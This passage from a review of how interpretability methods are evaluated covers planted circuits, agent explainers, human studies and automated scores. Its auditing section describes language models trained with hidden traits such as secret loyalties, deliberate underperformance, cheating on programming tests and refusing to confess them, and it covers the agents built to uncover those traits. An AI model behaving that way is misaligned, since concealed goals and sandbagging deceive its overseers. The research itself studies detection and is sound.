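| Letters → output | no | 0.4 |
| MLP 1 → output | no | 0.2 |
| Unused head → MLP 1 | no | 0.1 |
| Averaging head → MLP 2 | no | 0.05 |

Gupta and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve. If every true connection is paired with every false one, this area is the share of pairs in which the true connection has the higher score. Here, three true connections and four false ones make 12 pairs. The first two true connections outrank all four false ones, and the third outranks three, so the area is 11/12, or 0.92. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

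ACDC, a method that tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of its four competitors on the 16 main networks. One of the three was Subnetwork Probing, which had seemed about as good as ACDC in an earlier comparison that relied mostly on circuits found by hand. ACDC did not do significantly better or worse than the fourth, a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients.

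An explanation has to label what each component does as well as list the connections. Comparing it with the program can also expose a wrong label, such as "copies the latest x" for the averaging head, which an ablation score cannot do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, added correct labels to 84 of the InterpBench networks. An AI agent receives a circuit and five input-output examples, runs experiments, then describes the task and each component. It also gives each component one of five role tags. In the x-counting network, the MLP is an "indicator" and the head is an "aggregator".

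Suppose the agent describes the MLP correctly but tags the head a "router" that copies the latest x. The agent's tag accuracy is 1/2. Two language models then grade each description from 0 to 2, and the lower grade counts. If both models give the MLP's description a 2, but one gives the head's description a 1 and the other gives it a 0, the description score is (2 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. The table shows the actual results for agents based on four language models.

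| Agent's model | Role tags | Descriptions | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The description scores are the most informative. An agent that tagged every component a "mapper" would score 0.44, because 72 of the 163 components are mappers. An agent might also guess the whole task from the five examples without looking inside the network.

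Khan and colleagues still used people to check the language models that served as judges. Two raters graded 68 component descriptions, and the models' grades agreed substantially with theirs (Cohen's kappa was 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The raters could see the correct answer, so they only had to compare two descriptions. They did not have to decide whether an explanation matched an unknown mechanism, or show that they could use the explanation.

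### Functions and images with known parts

Researchers can also test an explainer on functions that are not neural networks. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides over 2,000 of them, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. The explainer can run a function on any inputs but cannot see its code. It then describes the function in words, code or both.

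For numeric functions, code *g* passes as a copy of the true function *f* if

average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)² < 0.1

over inputs from −128 to 128. This threshold can hide a local error. Suppose *f* is |x|, except that between 100 and 120 it returns values close to 64. Code that computes |x| everywhere is badly wrong in that interval, but its error is only about 0.03, so it passes.

A language model tests each description written in words by using it to pick the matching example from three examples of inputs and outputs. Guessing succeeds a third of the time. An agent based on GPT-4 scored 0.82 on this test for text-manipulating functions, but its code reproduced only 23% of them exactly. The test score is probably higher because a vague description is often enough to rule out two unrelated examples. Across all the functions, the best agent in 2023 failed to describe 48% adequately.

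In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth created images of 50 species of artificial birds, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They can render any bird with a part missing, and they include such birds in the training data, so removing a part avoids the images unfamiliar to the model that deleting pixels creates.

One of their scores compares the importance that an explanation gives each part with the drop in the network's output when that part disappears:

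score = ½ + ½ × average rank correlation

Another measure uses the sets of parts that are sufficient to identify a species. If the beak and wings are sufficient, an explanation that names the beak and tail gets 1/2, because it includes one of the two sufficient parts. An explanation that names all five parts gets full marks, so Hesse and colleagues also penalise naming parts whose removal barely matters.

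Hesse and colleagues know for certain how the birds were made, but not how a network recognises them. If the feet and tail are also enough to identify a bird, the second score gives full marks to an explanation that names them, even if the network looks only at the beak and wings. The first score depends on the network, but it assumes that each part contributes separately. If a network accepts either the beak or the wings, removing one of them would cause no drop, as in the OR example. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and call their part importances estimates. Judged against those estimates, all the tested methods were weak at ranking the parts, though they usually found the important areas.

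### Networks small enough to search completely

With a tiny network, researchers can examine every possible circuit instead of planting one. The XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied has 18 connections. Keeping or removing each one gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 circuits, and a computer can run them all on the four possible inputs. Researchers then know exactly which circuits compute XOR and can check whether a search method finds one.

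This kind of test can show that a method has missed a working circuit or accepted a broken one, but not which of the working circuits is the right one. Testing the circuits on other inputs, such as 0.2 or 10, may separate some of them, but XOR does not define the correct output for those inputs. The network's behaviour on them may depend on details of training, such as whether the examples contained noise.

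### A debate about the missing ground truth

Jessica Rumbelow, an interpretability researcher, argues for benchmarks of this kind in her LessWrong post *The Ground Truth Problem (Or, Why Evaluating Interpretability Methods Is Hard)*. She imagines two methods that explain the same cat classifier. One attributes its decisions to ears and whiskers, and the other to eyes and tails. Sanity checks can eliminate obviously bad methods, but they do not settle a disagreement between two that pass. She thinks choosing the explanation that looks more sensible is a terrible idea. She proposes testing methods on small models that researchers understand completely.

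In her simplest example, the model just adds its inputs. She writes that the correct importance of each input is then the input itself, so inputs of 5 and 1 should get 5 and 1, and that a method that returns anything else is not working perfectly. But the gradient is 1 for both inputs, because raising either by one raises the sum by one. Shapley values are 5 and 1 with a baseline of zero for both inputs, and 1 and 1 with baselines of 4 and 0. These results correctly measure different things, so even a fully understood model does not determine what "importance" should mean.

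One commenter makes this point more generally, agreeing that current methods lack a good ground truth and adding that tools tested in toy settings may not work on real structures, which are more complex and perhaps complex in a different way. The commenter also asks what a ground truth would look like, and argues that checking whether some neurons represent a car requires a precise definition of a car, which the commenter calls its "True Name". On this view, toy problems such as modular addition have a ground truth because researchers already have exact definitions of everything in them.

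The benchmarks support this. In the x-counting program, is_x has a definite value for every letter. By contrast, one of the FIND functions is supposed to respond to road transport, but it relies on a language model to rate each word, which gives "car" 0.98, "scooter" 0.54 and "bicycle" 0.41. Whether "road transport" is the right description depends on whether a bicycle counts. But not every purpose may need a precise definition. If an explanation only has to help someone predict the ratings, researchers can score it by how accurate the predictions are, without settling the definition of road transport.

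### Do planted circuits resemble learned ones?

Ordinary training may not produce anything like the circuit that a researcher forces a network to learn. InterpBench attempts to reduce this problem. Its networks have weights distributed much like those of ordinary networks. After ACDC removes the parts it identifies as irrelevant, their accuracy also tracks that of ordinary networks more closely than compiled networks' accuracy does. But each network performs only one small task, and Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them, because the networks have too few features.

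A method's failure on a planted circuit is good evidence against it only if the planting did not cause the failure. Lindner and colleagues treat compiled networks as a "minimum bar" that a method should clear before anyone trusts it on real models. Gupta and colleagues similarly expect methods that fail on their networks to fail on large language models. But they also found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until they passed every swap test. They suggest the small gradients as one reason some gradient-based methods did badly. Such methods might work better on an ordinary network.

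### Auditing tests

Researchers cannot give a large language model a known mechanism by compiling it from a program, but they can train it to have a known behaviour. In an auditing test, this behaviour is a hidden trait that investigators try to discover with and without interpretability tools. The difference in success rates measures how useful the tools are.

Some 2025 tests used human investigators. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), teams of three or four had to identify every deliberately underperforming model, avoid accusing the others and submit easy-to-follow evidence. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that talking to the models was not enough to find the underperforming ones. It also mentions another 2025 game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Such games are hard to repeat because the participants know the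 answer afterwards.

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 traits, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. They used two ways of planting each trait and two ways of training the model not to confess it. The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and makes ten guesses about its trait. It succeeds if a language model judges at least one guess correct. The table gives the agent's success rate with ordinary chat and with chat plus one tool.

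| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced first words, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering (changes the model's activations) | 22.3% |

The three best tools all have a second language model write many varied prompts, and none of them requires access to the target's activations. Five other tools do require this access, and their effect depended on how the target was trained. On the easiest group of models, which had learned their trait from documents describing it, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

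One trait in the easiest group was scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 when it could write the first words of the model's replies. Comparing the autoencoder only with chat would have greatly overstated its usefulness.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) control for this by varying how much a model reveals about itself. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions according to planted rules. Each rule has up to four conditions on ten facts. Some models explain their decisions truthfully, some give no explanation, and some confidently describe a different rule. An AI agent receives ten cases with the model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and predicts the model's decisions on other cases.

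Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help the best possible predictor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

*I* is the information about the new decision that the tool's output adds to the ten cases, the model's own explanation and the facts of the new case. When the models' explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. According to Zhong and colleagues, gradients reflected the facts that determined the decision, while the outputs of most other tools mainly reflected which facts were in the text and their values.

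Researchers also need to check that a model clearly shows its planted trait, because an investigator who misses a trait the model barely has may have made no mistake. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B for how clearly they showed their documented behaviour, and kept seven. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their own models may be too easy to audit, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with natural ones.

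Kane and colleagues therefore also tried behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search through many prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it had not run, but had found no angry outbursts. They trained 5% of the adjustable weights on examples of each behaviour. False claims about code reached 64% of their level under full training, and angry outbursts reached 0%. The answer treated as known is only as reliable as the search, which may have missed prompts that trigger angry outbursts.

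### When the user is an AI agent

The survey by Barez and colleagues gives formulas for explanation utility and debugging utility that compare people who have an explanation with people who do not. Both can be calculated just as well by comparing an AI agent's runs with and without the explanation. AuditBench's 11,648 investigations (56 models, 13 tool settings and 16 attempts at each combination) would be impractical with human teams. If a company plans to have AI agents audit its models, testing with agents is also the most direct test available, because the agents are the real users.

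The result applies to that agent, and a more capable one could change it in either direction. It might find more hidden traits by conversation alone, which would leave less for the tools to add. It might also use the tools better. The AuditBench agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In another case, the agent was examining a model that cheats on programming tests. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

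A tool can produce accurate clues without improving the investigation, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. Scoring only the tool's output does not detect this gap. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), for example, a language model judges how relevant a tool's description of the activations is to the planted trait. A high score means that the description contains a relevant clue, but an investigator might still not recognise it among the irrelevant ones.

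Success by an agent is also weak evidence that a person would understand the explanation. An agent with a computer can use a full list of a network's weights, which almost nobody can read. *Pando* comes closer to testing readability, because one language model must write the suspected rule in plain language and a second must apply it. If the second model succeeds, the text contains usable information. But a rule with four conditions can have 15 branching points with different thresholds. A language model may easily apply such a rule to 90 cases even though a loan officer would get confused.

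An AuditBench agent succeeds if one of its ten guesses is right, even if it gives people no reason to believe that guess. The human teams in the sandbagging game, by contrast, had to support every accusation with evidence that others could follow.

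## How human studies test explanations

An explanation that helps an AI agent find a hidden trait may not help people. To find out, researchers have to give it to people and record what they do. Most human studies use one of four designs, and a good score means something different in each.

| Design | What participants do | What a good score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Say how clear, satisfying or convincing an explanation is | Plausibility |
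| Prediction | Predict the model's output, or where a feature will be active | Understandability |
| Two-alternative forced choice | Pick which of two inputs activates a feature | Understandability, for the kind of inputs in the test |
| Real task | Make a decision or find a fault with the explanation's help | Usefulness |

Participants can often guess, and they may already know something about the subject, so researchers compare them with a control group that works without explanations. The utility formulas from Barez and colleagues take the difference between the two groups' success rates. Other studies divide one rate by the other, which can change which explanation scores higher. Suppose one explanation raises accuracy from 50% to 65% on an unfamiliar task, and another raises it from 75% to 93% on a familiar one. The first scores higher by ratio (1.30 against 1.24), and the second by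 difference (18 points against 15).

### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) introduced a forced-choice task for units of image models. A unit is a neuron, or a channel of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. Each unit is explained only with example images.

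*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the task on a much larger scale. The right side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate the unit, and the left side shows nine that activate it weakly. Two new "query" images, one of each kind, appear in the middle, and the participant picks the one that belongs with the images on the right. If the images on the right all contain stripes and those on the left do not, a zebra is a better choice than an egg. Participants don't have to describe the pattern, and the unit's recorded activity determines the correct answer.

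Borowski and colleagues showed participants examples that were either ordinary photographs or synthetic images, which a computer generates to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with the synthetic images. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with the photographs, and this was true of both experts and lay people.

In the 2023 study, 30 people answered for each unit. Suppose 24 of them choose correctly, so that *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 30. A standard 95% interval for the unit's true score, with *z* = 1.96, is

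(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which runs from about 0.63 to 0.90. The unit could be one that people often get wrong or one that they nearly always get right. The true uncertainty is probably a little larger, because three people saw each set of images, and one misleading set could therefore spoil three answers.

Averages over a whole model are much more precise. In a pilot, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, so the average of 84 units has a standard error of 0.15/√84, or 0.016. Zimmermann and colleagues tested about that many units per model to detect differences of 10 percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice.

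Zimmermann and colleagues tested 767 units from nine models. The smallest, GoogLeNet, was almost a decade old and had 6.8 million parameters, while the largest had 89 million. Some models had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. With photographs as examples, people scored around 80% on every model. None of the newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and some seemed slightly harder. They conclude that larger models and datasets do not make individual units easier to understand.

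The test behind the 80% figure was easy because its query images were among the most and least activating in ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues instead used query images from the 99th percentile of the unit's activity, scores dropped sharply on both models they tested. With synthetic examples, scores fell almost to chance. Units that were easy with extreme images did not necessarily stay easy. Participants had learned to recognise the images that activated a unit most, which helped them less than expected with images that activated it slightly less.

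The study used 76,000 responses after excluding more than 57,000 that failed its quality checks. Each participant earned $2.79 for 40 scored trials, so pay for the accepted responses comes to about $5,300. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. They released their data partly so that others could build automated versions of the task.

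### Right answers for the wrong reason

A participant can pass the forced-choice task by ruling out the wrong image. If the images on the left are full of corn and one query image shows corn, the other must be right, even if the participant doesn't know what activates the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They repeated the task for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry little information about it. Participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, compared with the 50% expected from chance.

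In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 had scored 80%. After subtracting the new baselines, Colin and colleagues put ViT-B/32 ahead, by about 26 points to 23. But the reversal depends on the decision to subtract. Suppose participants understand the unit in a share *u* of trials and do no better than the baseline *b* in the rest. The total score *s* is then u + (1 − u)b, so

u = (s − b) / (1 − b)

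This gives 58% for ResNet-50 and 57% for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. The control experiment is a good reason to distrust the original ranking, but not to reverse it. The experiment also left the weakly activating images on the screen, and these are part of the explanation, since seeing that a unit does not respond to corn, for example, helps a participant understand the unit a little.

For their main experiment, Colin and colleagues dropped the forced choice. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. For each feature, they showed people a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heat maps of where it was active in those photographs. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence. The analysis covers 377 people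 and about 13,400 responses.

To score a click, the researchers found the share *p* of the photograph's pixels with lower activity than the chosen spot. They also calculated this share for a spot of average activity, *m*:

score = ½ + ½ × (p − m) / (1 − m) if p ≥ m, and ½ × p/m otherwise

If *m* is 0.7, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75. A click on a spot of average activity scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But clicks spread evenly over the image would average 0.75 − *m*/2, which is 0.40 here. Random clicks score lower on features with small, intense active areas because those features usually have a higher *m*.

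The table gives the click scores out of 100. "Fit" is the similarity between a description and the feature's strongest image regions, and its chance level is 0.19. "Agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Model | Clicks | Fit | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
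| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The supervised models learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, trained for general use, and all did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, so measuring confidence alone would have ranked it first, but it came last on clicks and agreement.

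Colin and colleagues also conclude that a model's interpretability is unrelated to its performance, but six models are too few to establish this. Click scores had a correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, and fit had a correlation of −0.77 with performance on an image segmentation task. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but both are compatible with a fairly strong trade-off. Features with small active areas were easier for people to understand (correlation 0.91 with click scores), though the active areas and click scores come from the same heat maps.

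The study also relies on automated methods to grade responses. Colin and colleagues judged each click against heat maps from RISE, which is itself an explanation method. When they regraded the clicks with maps from another method, the order of the models stayed broadly similar. They used CLIP to measure how well a description fits the images. They acknowledge that this brings in CLIP's own biases, and that nobody has a direct way to check a free-form description against a feature.

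### Spotting a model's mistakes

Other studies test explanations of a model's decisions rather than its features. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of 50 people each to test whether explanations help people tell a model's right predictions from its wrong ones. They compared four methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heat maps. ProtoPNet points out regions that resemble prototypes, which are patches of training images, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

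In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to pick the right one, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Most of the studies used bird photographs, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The last column of the table covers photographs that the model had classified correctly.

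| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right answer picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

GradCAM was the best method in the distinction task. But when participants saw its heat maps one at a time, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Its advantage also disappeared when the model was wrong. Participants then picked the right species only 26.4% of the time, so the heat maps did not help them catch the model's mistakes.

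Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias and say that explanations create trust, but their experiment does not quite show this because it had no control group without explanations. People who know little about birds might accept most of a computer's answers even without explanations. A convincing explanation of a wrong prediction may also be faithful, since a heat map can correctly show which pixels led the model to its mistake.

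The results for the prototype methods are better evidence that people can misread an explanation. ProtoTree's explanations depend on the model rating two patches as similar, but participants' similarity ratings of the same pairs correlated at only 0.06 with the model's. A reader who sees two similar wings may assume that the model compared their shape, when it could have compared something else.

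*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) later objected that HIVE asks for overly fine-grained ratings, sorts the prototypes by class and hides how strongly each one was active, so participants do not follow the steps the model took. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because the originals overwhelmed people in their pilots. The full ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, but participants had to decide only the last two. This made the task possible, but the results may be too favourable to a method whose real explanations are much longer.

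### Learning to predict a model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether explanations teach people something about a model that they can apply to new cases. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and a saliency map for each, then predicted the model's answers on seven new images without maps. Removing the maps from the test matters because a map could give away the answer. If a method coloured the whole picture red whenever the model answered "wolf", people could predict the model's answers perfectly without learning how the model works.

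The score for each round is a ratio:

utility = P(correct after training with explanations) / P(correct after training without them)

The study used three pairs of categories. One model told huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow. Another distinguished two families of leaves that lay people could not easily tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. To control for the possibility that having any map made people try harder, one group of participants received maps that marked visually striking parts of the picture and had nothing to do with the model. Each condition had about 30 people. The table gives overall scores for these uninformative maps and three of the six methods. A score of 1 means no gain.

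| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the last round with huskies and wolves, people trained with GradCAM predicted 84.1% of the model's answers, and those trained without maps predicted 62.9%. Three methods helped significantly on this task and three on the leaves, but only SmoothGrad helped on both. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of the image the model used, but not which feature of that part mattered. The location is enough to explain the husky model, which uses the background, but a map that highlights a fox's ears does not show which kind of ear makes the model answer "red fox".

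The methods with the best deletion scores were not the most useful to people. Across methods and tasks, the relationship between deletion score and usefulness was weak and, if anything, negative. Usefulness therefore cannot be inferred from a faithfulness metric, or at least not from this one.

### Explanations that say nothing

Ratings are the easiest data to collect from people, so it matters whether people rate useful explanations higher than empty ones. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with chess puzzles. During practice, some participants received useful explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Others received *placebic* ones, which look like explanations but add no information, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third group received only the recommended move. All three groups then solved test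 puzzles without help.

The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds). The group with useful explanations averaged 0.129 on the test, equivalent to solving a two-move puzzle without mistakes in 30 seconds. The placebic group averaged 0.102, equivalent to 48 seconds, and the group without explanations averaged 0.110. Only the difference between useful and placebic explanations was statistically significant. The ratings did not differ significantly.

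About 30 ratings per group are too few to prove that people found the explanations equally good. Shymanski and colleagues excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. Some of these may have been honest attempts by people the explanations had not helped.

The second experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) is more convincing. In it, 189 people chose the age at which someone should start claiming US Social Security payments. A useful explanation said that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. A placebic one said only that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits. On the test, people in the useful group missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years in the placebic group and 2.87 in the group without explanations.

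The useful explanations again did significantly better than the placebic ones. Compared with no explanation, they led to significantly higher bonus payments for accuracy, but the difference in average error fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07). This time the researchers also tested whether the ratings were the same, allowing for a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the AI agent passed this test. Ratings of how much the explanations had helped did not differ significantly, but they did not pass the test.

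People's ratings of the practice session and of the explanations' helpfulness were related to how well they had done. Similarly, in HIVE, participants' ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they saw their results. Ratings therefore partly reflect how people think the task went. In both of Shymanski's experiments, though, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and the explanations taught a subject instead of describing the inside of a neural network. The experiments show that satisfaction ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in content, but not how often this happens with explanations produced by real methods.

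### Simplified tasks and substitute participants

Measuring performance avoids the problem with ratings, but a study may still test the wrong task. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that neither ratings nor people's ability to predict an AI system's decisions is a good guide to how well people and the system make decisions together. They recommend measuring that joint performance directly.

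Suppose the bank's model in the loan example makes the right decision for 80% of applicants. A loan officer who can predict every one of its decisions, and follows them all, will also be right 80% of the time. To do better, she has to know which decisions to overrule, and an explanation can make the model perfectly predictable without helping her identify them. Good results in a prediction study are therefore evidence that people understand a model, but not that they will catch its mistakes. A prediction or knowledge test is still the right choice for a study whose goal is understanding, such as the Social Security experiment.

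The participants can also differ from the people who will use the explanations. Most of the studies above recruited members of the public online. Kim and colleagues say an ideal test of explanations for a bird classifier would involve bird experts, who might notice details their participants missed. Experts could also be misled in ways lay people could not, for example by reading a familiar diagnostic sign into a vague heat map. Sometimes the difference does not matter, as when experts and lay people both did better with photographs than with synthetic images, but researchers cannot know this without testing both groups.

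Experts are hard to recruit, so studies that use them are often tiny. If three experts chose between a new method and an old one at random, all three would pick the new method one time in eight. Even with 50 participants, GradCAM's score of 71.2% in HIVE's distinction task has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, because individual scores varied widely.

### How rare human studies are

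For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 mentioned some kind of human testing in the title or abstract. The researchers read those papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested their explanations with people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

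The true share is almost certainly higher. To count as mentioning human testing, a title or abstract had to contain a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". The search left out "study", "survey" and "participants". The abstracts of both experiments with placebic explanations mention users and surveys but contain none of the required combinations, so they would count as papers without human testing.

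The search for papers on explainable AI was also narrow, because it required the abbreviation "XAI", or a word such as "interpretable" or "explainability" right beside "AI" or "machine learning". HIVE, the 2023 forced-choice study and the 2021 study of huskies and foxes have neither in their titles or abstracts, so they would not even be among the 18,254 papers.

Suh and colleagues do not report checking a sample of the 18,001 papers that the second search left out. If one in twenty of those included a human study, the number of papers with human studies would rise to about 1,030, or 5.6% of all the papers. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at only 7%. They cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated explanations with users. Conference papers may not be typical,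 but the comparison suggests that the keyword search missed many studies. Some of the papers counted also did not need a human study, for instance if they used explanations to discover a scientific principle that experts could check directly.

According to Kim and colleagues, the main obstacles to human studies are the time and expertise needed to design a study and build its interface. Cost does not fully explain why there are so few, since one of HIVE's studies with 50 participants cost $70, and Colin and colleagues put the price of testing one method on one of their tasks at $50.

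The 128 papers that did include people varied in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on only two or three experts. Many used college students, even where the intended users were pilots or doctors. Suh and colleagues also found that many evaluations asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, or whether they preferred the new explanation to one with obvious errors.

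## Automated measures built to stand in for human judges

Because human studies are slow, researchers have tried to predict their results by computer. They collect people's answers about a modest number of features or explanations, find a calculation that gives similar scores, and apply it to cases nobody has tested on people.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automates the forced-choice task for image models by replacing the human participant with DreamSim, a program that measures how similar two images look. DreamSim runs both images through several vision networks and calculates the cosine similarity of the outputs, which is 1 for identical images.

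Let E⁺ be the nine strongly activating example images and E⁻ the nine weakly activating ones. Of the two new images to choose between, q⁺ activates the unit strongly and q⁻ weakly. Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between an image q and the images in a set E. The program calculates how much closer each new image is to the strongly activating examples than to the weakly activating ones:

Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

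Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

It then converts the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ((Δ⁺ − Δ⁻) / 0.16), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 such tasks with different images. Suppose a unit responds to stripes, and the new images in one task are a zebra and an egg:

| New image | Similarity to strongly activating examples | Similarity to weakly activating examples | Difference |
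|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (q⁺) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Egg (q⁻) | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The total difference is 0.35, so p is σ(2.19), or 0.90. In a harder task, the total difference might be only 0.05, which makes p 0.58. If half of the unit's tasks are like the first and half like the second, its MIS is 0.74.

Both this paper and an earlier workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), print 0.16 as a multiplier instead of a divisor. This is probably a misprint. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the total difference cannot exceed 4, and multiplying by 0.16 would limit the score to σ(0.64), or 0.65. The papers report scores of 0.99, which are possible only if the difference is divided by 0.16.

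Like a human participant, the program can pass by ruling out the wrong image. If the zebra were equally similar to both sets of examples but the egg looked much more like the weakly activating ones, p could still be 0.90.

### How well the score matches people

The human scores came from the 2023 forced-choice study of nine models. Zimmermann and colleagues found that human and automated scores had a correlation of 0.98 across model averages and 0.80 across individual units. Even a perfect measure could not reach 1 across units, because a human score based on 30 answers is partly luck. They estimated a ceiling of 0.82 by simulating this luck. The automated measure is so close to that ceiling that showing another measure is better might require more human answers.

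The correlation of 0.98 across models is weaker evidence than the 0.80 across units, because averaging over many units hides errors on individual ones. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced DreamSim with two older measures of image similarity, the agreement across models remained strong, but the correlations across units were only about 0.5 and 0.7. Two of the nine models also appear several times, in different versions of the task, so part of the 0.98 may come from some versions being harder than others.

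They also made predictions before collecting new answers. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest from all those the 2023 study had not tested. The high group averaged 0.99 in both models, and the low group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. In a new study with 236 participants, people did best on the high group, worse on randomly chosen units and worst on the low group, and their scores were close to the predicted ones. The correlation across the new units was 0.85. It probably exceeds the earlier 0.80 because the units came from the two extremes, which are easier to tell apart. Still, the successful prediction is good evidence that the score can find units people will understand.

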